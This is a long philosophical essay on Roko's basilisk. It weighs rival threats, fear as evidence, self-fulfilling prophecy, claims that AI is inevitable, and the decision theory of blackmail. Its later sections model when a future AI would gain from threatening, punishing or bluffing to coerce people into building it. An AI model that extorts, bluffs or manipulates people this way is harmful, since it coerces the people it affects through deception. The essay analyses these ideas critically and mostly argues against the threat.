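Defenders of the threat reply that the possibilities are not symmetrical. Many people have heard of Roko's basilisk, and very few have heard of an AI that punishes those who obey it. A threat that nobody knows about can't change what anyone does, so an AI would have more to gain from carrying out the well-known threat.

A threat's fame would matter somewhat to an AI that could foresee or work out how people had reacted, but the number of people who gave in would matter more. Suppose a million people have heard of the basilisk and ten of them help out of fear, while a thousand have heard of the rival and ten of them hold back out of fear. The two threats have then had the same effect, though the basilisk is a thousand times more famous. Many people know the basilisk only as a strange story about an internet forum, and it doesn't frighten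 them into building anything.

The rival threat is also easy to think of. Anyone who hears that an AI might punish people who refuse to help it can ask whether one might punish helpers instead, so the basilisk's fame helps to spread both ideas. Before July 2010, neither threat had an audience. If fame determined which threat to take more seriously, someone in 2009 would have had no reason to favor the basilisk over its opposite.

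Defenders of Pascal's wager have similarly dismissed "cooked-up" gods, which nobody worships and philosophers invent only to challenge the wager. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack, 2012) offers a response based on decision theory. Even if a rule against cooked-up beings works for religion, it would not favour the basilisk, because a forum user made the basilisk up for a post about charitable giving.

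Commenters in the LessWrong discussion make a better point for the defenders. People will build future AIs for particular purposes, such as making money, so those AIs will not be a random sample of all possible minds. Pointing out that countless AIs are possible is therefore not enough to dismiss the basilisk. But this doesn't establish whom an AI would punish. Building an AI to run factories or write software doesn't make it more hostile to people who refused to help than to people who helped.

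There are also reasons to think the difference goes the other way. Most designers would not want their AI to torture anyone. If one did build an AI that punished people, it might more naturally target those who had knowingly helped to create a torturer than those who had stayed out of it. Both this argument and the appeal to fame rest on guesses about human values.

*Roko’s basilisk may work on humans* suggests that AIs clever enough to compete for influence over us would also be clever enough to cooperate. If they did, they might agree on a single threat that suited all of them, but they might equally agree that none of them should threaten anyone. The post itself treats the second kind of agreement as one of the most important objections to the basilisk. So the possibility of cooperation doesn't determine the sign of *p* − *r* either.

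### Fear as a reason and fear as evidence

Critics often call the basilisk an appeal to fear, which logic textbooks list as a fallacy. Whether the reasoning is fallacious depends on its conclusion. If the AI is likely enough, the threat that it would torture people who refused to help can be a good practical reason to help. But it is bad reasoning to conclude that the AI will exist because it would be terrifying, since how much we would dislike something has no bearing on whether it will happen.

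The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains that Pascal offered prudential reasons for believing in God, not evidential ones. He did not claim that the prospect of Hell made God's existence more likely.

An ordinary threat is often some evidence that there is someone to fear. If a farmer finds a note saying that his barn will burn unless he leaves money under a stone, he can infer that somebody wrote the note. Nobody has sent the basilisk's threat. The people who fear it worked it out themselves or read it on a forum, and they could have done so whether or not such an AI would ever exist.

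The size of the threat can also influence people's beliefs less openly. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* places the burden of proof on those who say that the AI will not torture the paper's author, because of the "immense asymmetry" in what the author has at stake. High stakes are a reason to ask for stronger proof of safety, as when engineers inspect a bridge before letting a train onto it, but they don't make the bridge more likely to be weak. In this case they don't favour either action, since the rival AI's punishment for helping would be just as bad, and anyone who wanted to help could be asked for the same proof.

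However, if 10,000 engineers are so afraid of an AI that they have begun to build it, their fear is good evidence that it will exist. The same post similarly treats the large number of people disturbed by the basilisk as a sign that an AI would gain from punishing, since some of them seem likely to act on their fear. This inference is legitimate in principle, but it requires evidence of what those people do, because someone can worry about the basilisk for a month without giving anyone a dollar.

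The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* says that people who find the basilisk deeply disturbing are not approaching it logically. That may well be true of many of them, but it doesn't refute the argument, because people who think illogically can still fear a real danger.

### Rejecting an argument before finding the flaw

A commenter on LessWrong compared the basilisk to the ontological argument for God. In the best-known form of that argument, God is the greatest being we can conceive, and a being is greater if it exists, so God must exist. Many people are sure this is wrong but can't say where the mistake is. The commenter felt the same about the basilisk, and added that if a theory of rational choice led to it, that would be a reason to reject the theory.

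Another commenter objected that superintelligence and great extensions of the human lifespan also sound implausible. The commenter considered plausibility a sensible guide to which ideas deserve our time but a terrible test of truth, and argued that someone who has begun to study an idea seriously can no longer rely on how plausible it sounds.

The first commenter's response seems fair when there are strong independent grounds for doubting the conclusion. Imagine ten million equally startling claims, of which 100 are true. Suppose clever people can argue for all of the true claims and 5% of the false ones in ways we cannot fault. We would then face 100 such arguments for true claims and about 500,000 for false ones, so any given argument would have only about a 1-in-5,000 chance of having a true conclusion. It would be sensible to disbelieve it even before finding the mistake.

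Critics can also fairly reject a form of argument that proves too much. In the eleventh century the monk Gaunilo answered the ontological argument by using the same steps to "prove" the existence of a perfect island. He could show that a step was faulty without identifying which one. The example of an AI that punishes helpers raises a similar objection to the basilisk, since the wager's reasoning can support both helping to build an AI and refusing to help.

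Rejecting an argument because of its conclusion is unfair if the conclusion merely sounds odd, as the claim that the Earth moves once did. Rejecting it this way also doesn't show which premise is false. Someone who rejects timeless decision theory because of the basilisk is therefore being hasty, since nobody has shown that the theory requires people to give in to the threat.

Disbelieving the conclusion is not enough to justify refusing, because this argument uses Pascal's kind of reasoning, which is aimed at people who don't believe. A reader who gives the conclusion only a 1-in-5,000 chance firmly disbelieves it, but her expected loss from refusing is still 10¹⁵ ÷ 5,000, or 200 billion. To justify refusing, she also needs either a rule for small probabilities or the argument that she has no better reason to fear this AI than its opposite.

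### The basilisk as a religious idea

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, has studied the basilisk as an example of "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns in communities that regard themselves as secular. In the abstract of her conference paper *Don’t read this post*, Singler (2016) wrote that she would "not debate the logic, or validity" of the thought experiment. She was interested in how its resemblance to theological arguments reveals the boundary that LessWrong's members draw between religion and their own rationalism.

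*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments and how people on LessWrong reacted to it. It finds a tension between the community's open atheism, including its mockery of "Goddists", and its expectation of a powerful being with its own purposes. In *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, Singler told The Last Word on Nothing that it was interesting to see an "explicitly secular community" adopting religious stories and categories.

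In the 2026 conference paper *Punished by the Future*, Kwiatkowski calls the basilisk a "vernacular theology", roughly a theology that ordinary people make for themselves. He analyses discussions in online rationalist communities and threads of people's reactions. In his account, people treat a hypothetical future intelligence as though it were already real, and so come to see themselves as material for it to use. He describes the result as a dark mirror of Silicon Valley's utopian hopes, in which the machine traps people instead of freeing them from their bodies.

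If Kwiatkowski is right, the basilisk could weaken people's sense that they have a choice about building AI, and people who think the matter is already decided are less likely to resist. But people who post in reaction threads have usually reacted strongly, so the threads are a poor guide to how many people feel they have no choice.

An argument's resemblance to religion does not show that it is false. Floods are a real danger, even though stories thousands of years old describe one as a punishment for humanity. The comparison with Pascal's wager is more useful as a guide to objections, because philosophers have been criticizing the wager for more than three centuries. An important difference is that people who bet on the basilisk by helping to build it make it more likely to exist, whereas betting on God does not affect whether God exists.

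## Whether a loop that is consistent gives a reason to believe it

Because people who help the basilisk make it more likely to exist, its defenders have an argument that Pascal lacked. If enough people believed in the AI and acted on the belief, it would exist. It is tempting to go one step further and drop the "if":

- If enough people believed that the AI was coming, they would build it.
- Therefore the AI is coming.

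The loop's consistency doesn't show that the AI will be built. A beach would be full if the whole town went there, but that is no reason to expect a crowd. To be valid, the argument also needs the premise that enough people will believe the AI is coming. That claim about other people needs evidence, such as surveys, budgets or what people do when they hear the threat.

The loop's consistency can't replace this evidence, because *q* = *f*(*q*) can have two solutions. In the funding example, one of them was that the AI would almost certainly not come.

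A careful reader will accept the argument only if she expects enough others to accept it. If the others are equally careful, each of them is also waiting to learn what the rest think. The argument gives none of them a reason to accept it first, so it would not supply the missing premise by persuading them. It could still spread among careless readers, but the evidence for its conclusion would then be the number of those readers.

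### One hundred people

The earlier example of 1,000 potential donors can be scaled down to 100 people, at least 60 of whom must help if the AI is to exist. As before, helping costs 10, and if the AI comes to exist, everyone who did not help loses 100. For any one person, the result depends on how many of the other 99 help:

| Others who help | She helps | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 59 | −10 | 0 |
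| 60 to 99 | −10 | −100 |

If all 100 people help, anyone who stopped would lose 100 instead of 10, because the remaining 99 are more than enough to build the AI. If nobody helps, a lone helper would spend 10 on an AI that still could not exist. Both outcomes are stable because nobody gains by changing course alone. No other number of helpers is stable. With 30 helpers, each could save 10 by stopping. With 70, each of the 30 who refused could cut their loss from 100 to 10 by joining.

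All of them would prefer the outcome in which nobody helps, and it is also harder to disturb. If all 100 are helping, 41 of them can agree to stop together. With only 59 helpers left, there is no AI, and each of the 41 is 10 better off. None of them would gain by breaking the agreement, although a member who doubted the others might break it out of caution. But if nobody is helping, no group can benefit its members by starting, because each would end up 10 worse off.

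The example makes precise the objection that the AI cannot punish anyone unless people give in first. But a frightened person can't tell from it how many others will help. As in the larger group, she should help only if she thinks it more than 10% likely that enough of them will. If she thinks each of the other 99 is 50% likely to help, independently of the rest, the chance that 60 or more will is about 2%, and she refuses. At 55% each, the chance is about 15%, and she helps. So she will help only if she already expects more than half of the others to help.

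The economist Thomas Schelling found that people who need to coordinate without talking often settle on whatever option stands out. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place, most chose Grand Central Station at noon. A famous prophecy could make helping stand out in the same way. But doing nothing stands out too, because that is what everyone was doing before they heard of the AI and what they would all prefer.

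### Builders who are not afraid

The natural reply is that some people would build the AI for other reasons, such as money or curiosity. Suppose 60 of the 100 have such reasons and ignore the threat. The AI will then exist whatever the other 40 do. Each of the 40 loses 10 by helping and 100 by refusing, so they all help.

Anyone who believes the threat now has a good reason to help, but the prophecy is no longer self-fulfilling, as with Gilfoyle's inevitable AI. The 40 frightened people spent 400 between them, but their fear made no difference to whether the AI exists.

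The result is quite different if only 59 people would build the AI anyway. Now the other 41 decide whether it exists, and it takes only one of them to give in. They would all do best if they all refused. But suppose one of them thinks that each of the other 40 has a 1% chance of giving in. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33,

so refusing would cost her 33 on average, and she helps. Without any committed builders, she had to think each of the others more than 50% likely to help. Now even 0.3% is enough.

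Fear therefore has the most influence when the people who want the AI for its own sake are almost able to build it. With one more builder, they could build it anyway, and fear would have no effect on whether it exists. To know which case we are in, we have to find out how many of these builders there are, and we can't learn that from the threat.

### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Some philosophers think a person can be right to believe something without evidence if believing it will help make it true. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, William James imagines that he is climbing in the Alps and can escape danger only by making a difficult leap. He has never made such a jump, so he has no evidence that he can. Confidence steadies his feet and he succeeds. But if he is afraid, or has just read "The Ethics of Belief", in which W. K. Clifford condemned all belief on insufficient evidence,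 he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. James thinks the climber would be wise to believe he will succeed.

In the title essay of the same collection, *The Will to Believe* (1897), James gives an example closer to the loop. A few robbers can loot a whole train of individually brave passengers because the robbers can count on one another, whereas each passenger expects that if he resists, they will shoot him before anyone backs him up. If each passenger believed the whole carriage would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob a train.

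James is right about the carriage as a whole. But if only one passenger believes that everyone will rise, he stands up alone and the robbers shoot him. Holding the belief does not make it true. The climber's confidence works because it affects what he himself does, whereas the passenger's belief would come true if the others shared it, which he cannot control.

The train robbery is also an awkward example for using James to defend the basilisk. The robbers succeed because their victims distrust one another, and distrust also leads the 100 people to build the AI. Faith that the others will refuse to build it would help them.

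James allowed people to choose what to believe only when the choice is important, they cannot avoid it, and evidence cannot settle it. For most people, whether to believe that someone will build a powerful AI is not such a choice, because there is evidence about it and a reader who has no part in the decision can leave the question open.

### One person's belief about what millions will do

David Velleman gave a more exact account in "Epistemic Freedom" (1989). He thinks an intention is a belief about what one will do that comes true because one holds it. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains this with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. On Velleman's theory, everyone wants to know what they are doing, which gives Tamsin an extra motive to do whatever she expects to do. She does whichever of the two she believes she will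 do, so either belief would be true if she held it. Velleman concludes that she may adopt whichever belief she likes, even if she has strong evidence that she will do the opposite.

This freedom can extend to what other people do. In an example that Velleman adapts from Elizabeth Anscombe, a doctor predicts where a nurse will take a patient. The nurse acts on what the doctor says, so the doctor will be right whatever he predicts, within reason.

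However, Velleman requires the believer to have evidence that the belief would make itself true. Tamsin loses her freedom if she learns that someone has glued her to her armchair. The doctor has this evidence about a nurse on his own ward, but he wouldn't have it about a nurse in another country. Someone who privately comes to believe that millions of people will bring about an AI is in an even worse position. Suppose that if a million people believed in the AI, its chance of existing would rise from 5% to 90%. On average, each of them would add less than one in a million to that chance. If only one person believed in it, the chance would rise to about 5.0001%, and her belief would very probably be false.

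*The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill 2016) includes a similar restriction in its definition. A belief is self-fulfilling only for a particular believer in a particular context, and the most likely examples concern the believer's own life, because beliefs mostly affect the world through the people who hold them. A president who believes that her country will build the AI might be in the doctor's position, since officials act on what she says. But on Velleman's account she would be just as free to believe that it won't, and the loop gives her no reason to choose one belief over the other.

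In the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton quotes Velleman's distinction between a causally open future and an epistemically open one. The future is causally open if nothing yet determines how it will turn out. It is epistemically open for someone if the facts don't limit her to one correct description of it, as when the doctor would be right about the nurse whatever he said. Whether the AI will exist may well be causally open, but it is not epistemically open for an ordinary citizen, because she can't make either prediction true by believing it.

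Other philosophers reject Velleman's licence even where it seems most secure. Fernandes agrees with Paul Grice, Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya that we can be justified in holding a belief without having been justified in forming it. In one example, Carlo gets whatever he believes Santa will bring him, because his mother, Tamsin, finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believed he would get a toy bear, he would be right. But before he believes it, he has no more reason to expect a bear than any other toy, and learning that his mother buys the presents doesn't change that.

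Antill considers an eccentric millionaire who will give you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. To find out whether you will be one, you need to know whether you believe it. But people usually find out whether they believe something by asking whether it is true, and here that depends on whether you believe it. Antill concludes that your evidence doesn't support belief, disbelief or even suspended judgment. He thinks you should treat the question as a decision and believe whatever would be best if it were true. If the 100 people could decide together, his advice would be to believe that nobody will help. So one of the most generous accounts of self-fulfilling belief doesn't support the basilisk either.

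*Epistemic freedom revisited* (Antill 2018) also distinguishes trying to acquire a true belief from trying to believe what is true. The two aims usually lead to the same belief. But someone who adopts a prophecy because it would be true if she believed it makes sure she is right without finding out what will happen. *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility* (2021) goes further, arguing that we ought not to believe some things even though we could not be wrong about them if we did, because believing them would make our beliefs worse overall.

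Marxen argues in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* that if it is rational to believe something, it must be rational to act as if it were probably true. You might have strong evidence that you will use your toothbrush again, but also know that if you came to believe you wouldn't, you would throw it away and make the belief true. Several philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that a belief like this can be rational. Marxen disagrees, because it would be silly to buy a new toothbrush when you fully expect to keep using the old one. Likewise, if one of the 100 people has good evidence that hardly anyone will help, it would be silly for her to pay 10 merely because everyone would help if everyone expected it.

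In a second paper, *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, Marxen argues that the view conflicts with a plausible principle of logic. If it is rational to believe something, it should also be rational to believe that either it or something else is true. But suppose the eccentric millionaire pays only for the belief "I will be a millionaire". Someone who believes only "I will be a millionaire or an astronaut" gets nothing, so her belief is probably false. Silva (2023) defends the rationality of self-fulfilling beliefs against this argument in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*. The dispute is about cases where a person's own belief is enough to make it true. A single reader of Roko's post cannot bring about the AI just by believing in it, so Silva's defence would not justify that belief even if it is right.

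### The idle argument

A prophecy can also affect what people do by making them give up. If the AI is going to exist anyway, there may seem to be no point in opposing it. Ancient philosophers knew this kind of reasoning as the idle argument. Cicero, in *On Fate*, gives it roughly as follows:

- If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
- If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
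- One or the other is your fate.
- Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero says that if we accepted this argument we would never do anything. He also points out that it can be put just as well without the word "fate", by saying that it has been either true or false from all eternity that you will recover.

According to Cicero, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that some facts are simple and others are complex. "Socrates will die on that day" is simple, because the day of his death is fixed whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we can't add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Nor can we say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Calling the doctor can be as much a part of your fate as recovering. The English translation at the Logic Museum uses the word "condestinate" for events linked in this way.

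The idle argument fails because "this will happen" does not imply "this would happen whatever I did". Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of recovering if she calls a doctor and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If she is going to call one, she can correctly believe that she will probably recover, but she would be wrong to infer that she doesn't need to call.

Like Milo's wrestling match, building an AI can't happen without people to do it. Even if somebody knew for certain that the AI would exist in 2035, it would not follow that it would exist whether or not engineers designed it and power stations supplied the electricity. If the AI is fated to exist, their work is fated too, and if it is fated never to exist, the opposition that stops it may also be fated. If the idle argument were sound, helping to build the AI would be pointless as well, so a fatalist who helps must have some other reason,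 such as fear of punishment.

Chrysippus's answer did not satisfy Carneades, who argued that if earlier causes make everything happen by necessity, nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Scholars still disagree about how well the Stoics can answer such arguments. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that one later version of the idle argument is a real problem for them. But this dispute about free will applies equally to every human action, so it gives no special reason to think AI is beyond human control.

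"It would happen without me" is a more modest claim, and it is often true. If 70 of the 100 people help, each of them can correctly say it, because the other 69 would be enough. But if 11 of them stopped, the remaining 59 would be too few to build the AI. Those 11 could therefore prevent it together, even though none of them makes a difference alone.

### Claims that AI is inevitable

In September 2026 an essay in Defector, an American sports and culture website, criticised the way people in the AI industry talk about the future. Two Anthropic engineers, one of whom had quit, had warned on Twitter that AI could kill everyone, and one put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The essay objects that most people who make such predictions keep building AI. It argues that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and to discuss how to build it instead of whether to.

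According to the essay, Roko's basilisk relies on the same trick and is an "enticement to abandon the concept of human intention altogether". On this reading, people decide what humanity is like, assume it will never change, and then react to the resulting future as if it had already happened.

This is a good criticism of anyone who concludes from "people will probably build it" that "there is no point in deciding not to". The essay is less convincing about motives, because it suggests cynical marketing and self-importance but offers little evidence of what the people it criticises think. It also ridicules the idea that existing AI could be dangerous, but its point about inevitability doesn't depend on that, and would be more urgent if the danger were real.

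Many people who call AI inevitable are making a forecast and are not necessarily fatalists. They base it on the number of groups that could build AI, what those groups stand to gain and how hard it would be to get them all to stop. Suppose that five laboratories each have an independent 50% chance of building a powerful AI by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If one laboratory closes, the chance is still about 94%. An engineer at that laboratory can reasonably conclude that closing it would make little difference.

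If all five closed, the chance would be zero, so the forecast of 97% assumes that they won't. There may be good evidence for this assumption, since rivals distrust one another, technical knowledge spreads, and it can be hard to check whether everyone is keeping to an agreement. But people have sometimes held back from a technology. Many countries prohibit human cloning, for example, though far fewer people stood to profit from that than from AI. Both sides can argue from ordinary evidence, without appealing to fate or to the loop.

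A person can also ask how to build AI without having given up on human choice. Suppose a powerful AI is 90% likely to exist and would then have a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, for an overall risk of 18%. A campaign that cut the chance of the AI existing to 89% would lower the overall risk to 17.8%. Safety research that cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15% would lower the overall risk to 13.5%, so on these figures a worried person should choose the research. If a campaign could cut the chance of the AI existing to 50%, the overall risk would fall to 10%, and she should join the campaign.

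But how much a campaign can achieve depends partly on how many people think it is hopeless. If everyone worried about AI does safety research because a ban seems impossible, a ban becomes less likely. When all 100 people are helping, 41 of them could prevent the AI, but not if each is convinced that it is coming anyway. A forecaster who calls AI inevitable should say whether she means that it will come even if many people try to stop it or only that few will try, since evidence that few will try doesn't show that many would fail.

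The Defector essay concedes "Maybe they are right" and accepts that destroying all existing AI infrastructure might achieve nothing in the long run, but it adds that there is at least one way to find out. But the result of such an attempt could be hard to interpret. If one country closed its laboratories and another built the AI anyway, this would show that one country could not stop it alone, but not that all countries together couldn't have.

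## Whether the threat could work between a future AI and a person

Someone who is sure that a powerful AI is coming still has no reason to help build it unless it would punish her for refusing. Her fear is well founded only if the AI would have a reason to carry out the punishment and she can know that it would.

### Once Alice has refused

In the example of Alice and Bob, if Alice pays, she loses 10 and Bob gains 10. If Bob punishes her, she loses 100 and he loses 1. Once she has refused, punishing her gains him nothing, so he won't do it if he follows causal decision theory. In a 2014 statement reprinted in the LessWrong post *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to Roko's basilisk.

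Punishment can be worthwhile as a policy, though. With these payoffs, Bob profits from punishing everyone who refuses if the threat makes more than 1/11 of people pay. If 10 people out of 110 pay, Bob collects 100 and spends 100 punishing the rest, so he breaks even.

This assumes that nobody would have helped without the threat. Suppose 30 out of 100 people would help the AI anyway, because they like the idea of it, and the threat raises the number to 35. Bob gains 50 from the extra five helpers but loses 65 by punishing the others, so he would have done better without the threat. He needs at least 37 helpers for the threat to benefit him.

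A more horrible punishment makes it harder for Bob to profit. If he punishes people by running simulations of them, a punishment ten times longer costs him about ten times as much, and he breaks even only if half of them pay. If it is a thousand times longer, 99% of them have to pay. An AI that gained enormously from each helper could still gain overall from longer punishments, but one donor's money is unlikely to be worth that much to it. A bigger punishment could make up for a smaller probability in the wager about the AI, but here its size is a reason to doubt that the AI would carry it out.

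Defenders of the threat suggest that the AI could save resources by punishing only a few refusers, chosen at random. But if it punishes one refuser in a thousand, a thousand times as severely, Alice's expected loss is still 100 and Bob's is still 1, so he gains nothing from the harsher punishment.

### Why bluffing is better still

Bob does best if Alice believes that he would punish her when in fact he wouldn't. His payoffs are:

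| | Alice pays | Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bob would really punish her | 10 | −1 |
| Bob is bluffing | 10 | 0 |

A successful bluff brings in just as much as a real commitment, and a failed one costs nothing. Bob therefore has a reason to commit himself only if Alice might see through a bluff. Let *a* be the chance that she pays if Bob seems committed, and *d* the chance that she detects a bluff, and assume that she never mistakes a real commitment for a bluff. Commitment is worth 11*a* − 1 to him and bluffing is worth 10*a*(1 − *d*), so commitment is better if

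*a*(1 + 10*d*) > 1.

If she is 50% likely to pay, Bob should commit himself when she can detect more than one bluff in ten. If she is 20% likely to pay, she has to detect more than four in ten for committing himself to be the better choice. If she can't detect bluffs at all (*d* = 0), bluffing is at least as good for Bob as committing himself, however likely she is to pay.

Yudkowsky made the same point without the algebra. An AI that could influence people this way would much prefer them to believe in the punishment without having to use any resources to carry it out. He thought two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other and a strong wish to cooperate might be able to rule out this kind of cheating. A person would need similar knowledge of the AI to give it a reason to punish her, and Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth", himself included, had it, even if they were trying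 to get blackmailed. He said there were further obstacles, but he would not describe them in case somebody found a way around them. Nobody else can assess those obstacles, so they shouldn't count for much.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post by a LessWrong moderator for frightened readers, bases the objection on computing power. The moderator would want "at least a planet-sized brain" before trying to simulate an AI in enough detail to make a specific deal with it. This form of the objection seems weaker, and the post itself quotes a reason to doubt it. Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about this kind of cooperation, argues that agents can use short proofs about each other and don't need simulations.

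One of Critch's examples is Payor's lemma. Let *x* be "we all cooperate", and let □*x* mean that somebody can prove *x*. Suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. In symbols, the agents' rule is

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*,

and *x* follows from it in six lines of logic. There is no endless chain in which Alice imagines Bob imagining Alice. But the proof starts from a premise about how the other agents decide, and nobody can establish such a premise about an AI that has no design yet. So what Alice lacks is information about Bob, and a bigger brain would not supply it.

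Defenders of the threat answer that she doesn't need to know much about a superintelligence's mind, because most of it has nothing to do with whether it punishes people. They say the part that does is a short argument that a person can follow. One of them argues that, in the same way, someone who could never beat a strong chess program can still predict that it will value a queen above a pawn.

We can often predict roughly what a cleverer agent will do. For example, we can predict that a strong chess program won't give up a pawn for nothing, and punishing Alice after she has refused looks like a similar waste. Alice can understand the argument for punishment without knowing whether the AI would act on it. An AI might work through the argument and then decide not to spend the resources, and from 2026 she could not tell it apart from one that would punish her.

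This objection shows that Alice's fear is poorly founded, but not that it has no effect. If she mistakenly believes in the punishment and pays, Bob gets his 10 without having to bluff. The loop only requires people to help create the AI, so it could work even if their fear is mistaken.

### What Alice gains by refusing

Suppose Bob can tell who would pay, and threatens only those people. If Alice would refuse, he leaves her alone, because punishing her would cost him 1 and gain him nothing.

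Now suppose that he punishes anyone who refuses with probability *u*, whatever they are like, perhaps because he can't tell people apart. With the same payoffs as before, Alice should refuse as long as *u* is below 0.1. For a real person, *u* must also account for the chance that the AI will never exist. If she thinks the AI is 50% likely to exist, she should pay only if the chance that it would then punish her for refusing is more than one in five.

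Alice's refusal protects her best against an AI that understands people well. Suppose that 20 people in 100 give in to the threat and the other 80 never would. Bob gains 200 from the 20 and loses 1 for each person he punishes, so punishing all 80 leaves him with 120. If he can recognise the people who would never give in, he can spare them and keep the whole 200. An AI that can't recognise them may still gain by punishing everyone who refuses, including Alice. But once people know that determined refusers go free, the 20 have a reason to become determined refusers too, and if they do, Bob gains nothing from the threat.

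### Blackmail in decision theory

Alice may not stay determined once a threat has already begun. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) studies such a case, in which a person threatens an AI. The AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has the AI's program, and can predict it perfectly, has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, it can be stopped only if the AI pays $100 million within 24 hours. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

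If the AI follows CDT, it pays, because the virus is already out and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI had been certain to refuse, he would not have released it, and neither would have lost anything.

Soares and Fallenstein's remedy is for the AI to choose a policy, which is a plan for how to respond to anything it might observe. The policy "pay if the virus is out" costs $100 million, while "refuse if the virus is out" leads to no virus. The second policy is better, so the AI refuses even if it sees that the virus is out. Refusing looks perverse at that point, but the researcher's prediction was about what the AI would do in that situation.

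Yudkowsky and Soares apply functional decision theory (FDT) to a similar case, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who follows FDT compares what would happen if her decision procedure answered "pay" with what would happen if it answered "refuse". If it answers "pay", the blackmailer almost certainly starts the program and the victim loses $1,000, whereas if it answers "refuse", the blackmailer almost certainly never starts it. The victim therefore refuses, even after receiving the blackmailer's letter.

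Following FDT protects a victim only from threateners who are good at recognising that she would refuse, because FDT does not recommend refusing in every case. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the victim refuses. At any error rate above 0.1%, she pays. Alice's threshold of 0.1 comes from the same comparison, between what the victim loses by giving in and the chance that refusing brings the harm anyway.

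In these two cases followers of CDT pay, although the basilisk is popularly thought to endanger people who accept unusual theories of choice. Followers of EDT have a different weakness. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether the scandal is real asks for $100 million. He sends his message only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. Once the message arrives, paying is a sign of no scandal, so an AI that follows EDT pays. On average, it loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, whereas an AI that refused would lose only 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Someone who donated to AI research because donors seem likelier to escape punishment could be making the same mistake.

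The threats involving the virus and the secret are also more credible than the basilisk's. Both threateners start a process before the victim chooses, and it can then cause the harm without any further decision from them. An AI that doesn't exist can't start a program in 2026, so it would have to decide to punish Alice later, when it had nothing to gain. So she can ignore its threat, which is less strange than refusing while the virus is running.

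Soares and Fallenstein describe a third case, retro blackmail, that bears on whether such an AI would turn itself into a punisher. The researcher now has a copy of the AI's original program, and afterwards the AI can rewrite itself so that it can never pay. An AI that follows CDT declines. It reasons that the researcher will base his prediction on the old copy, which it can no longer affect, so the change would only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. In one model of the case, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

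By the same reasoning, a CDT-following AI would not harm people for what they did before it existed. When it starts running in 2035, people in 2026 will already have made their predictions about it and acted on them. It has no reason to rewrite itself into an agent that punishes them, though it might well commit itself to punishing people who refuse it from then on. The basilisk therefore requires an AI that starts out with a different theory of choice, or one that wants revenge for its own sake.

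If Alice and Bob both follow something like FDT, the outcome is much less clear. Bob has no reason to punish Alice if she is set on refusing, but she has a reason to give in if Bob is set on punishing refusal. Each wants the other to be the one who responds. The mechanical blackmail problem specifies that the blackmailer reacts to her prediction of the victim, but nothing specifies who responds to whom in the basilisk. Yudkowsky said in 2010 that agents could obviously accept beneficial trades and ignore blackmail, but he admitted that nobody had proved it. Soares and Fallenstein concede that there is no satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm gave a different answer, and both Alice's defence and Bob's threat rely on such an account.

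### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. His blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, based on his report, explains why he thinks the theory is wrong. He asks the reader to imagine that she can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and nobody will ever blackmail her again. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. Telling her that people who refuse seldom get blackmailed doesn't help, because someone is blackmailing her now.

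Many readers will probably agree with him. But the example is a little unfair to FDT, which also takes the price into account. If ruin is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets refusers less than once in a million times. Otherwise, it recommends paying.

Schwarz argues more generally that whether FDT does better depends on how we measure performance. Among 10,000 people who would refuse to pay in the mechanical blackmail case, an error rate of 0.09% means that nine receive a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $9 million. Among 10,000 who would pay, all receive a letter and lose $1,000 each, for a total of $10 million. The refusers do better as a group, but each of the nine would have saved $999,000 by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the groups. Schwarz thinks it is more reasonable to compare people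 who already face the same choice, though he says he can't prove it.

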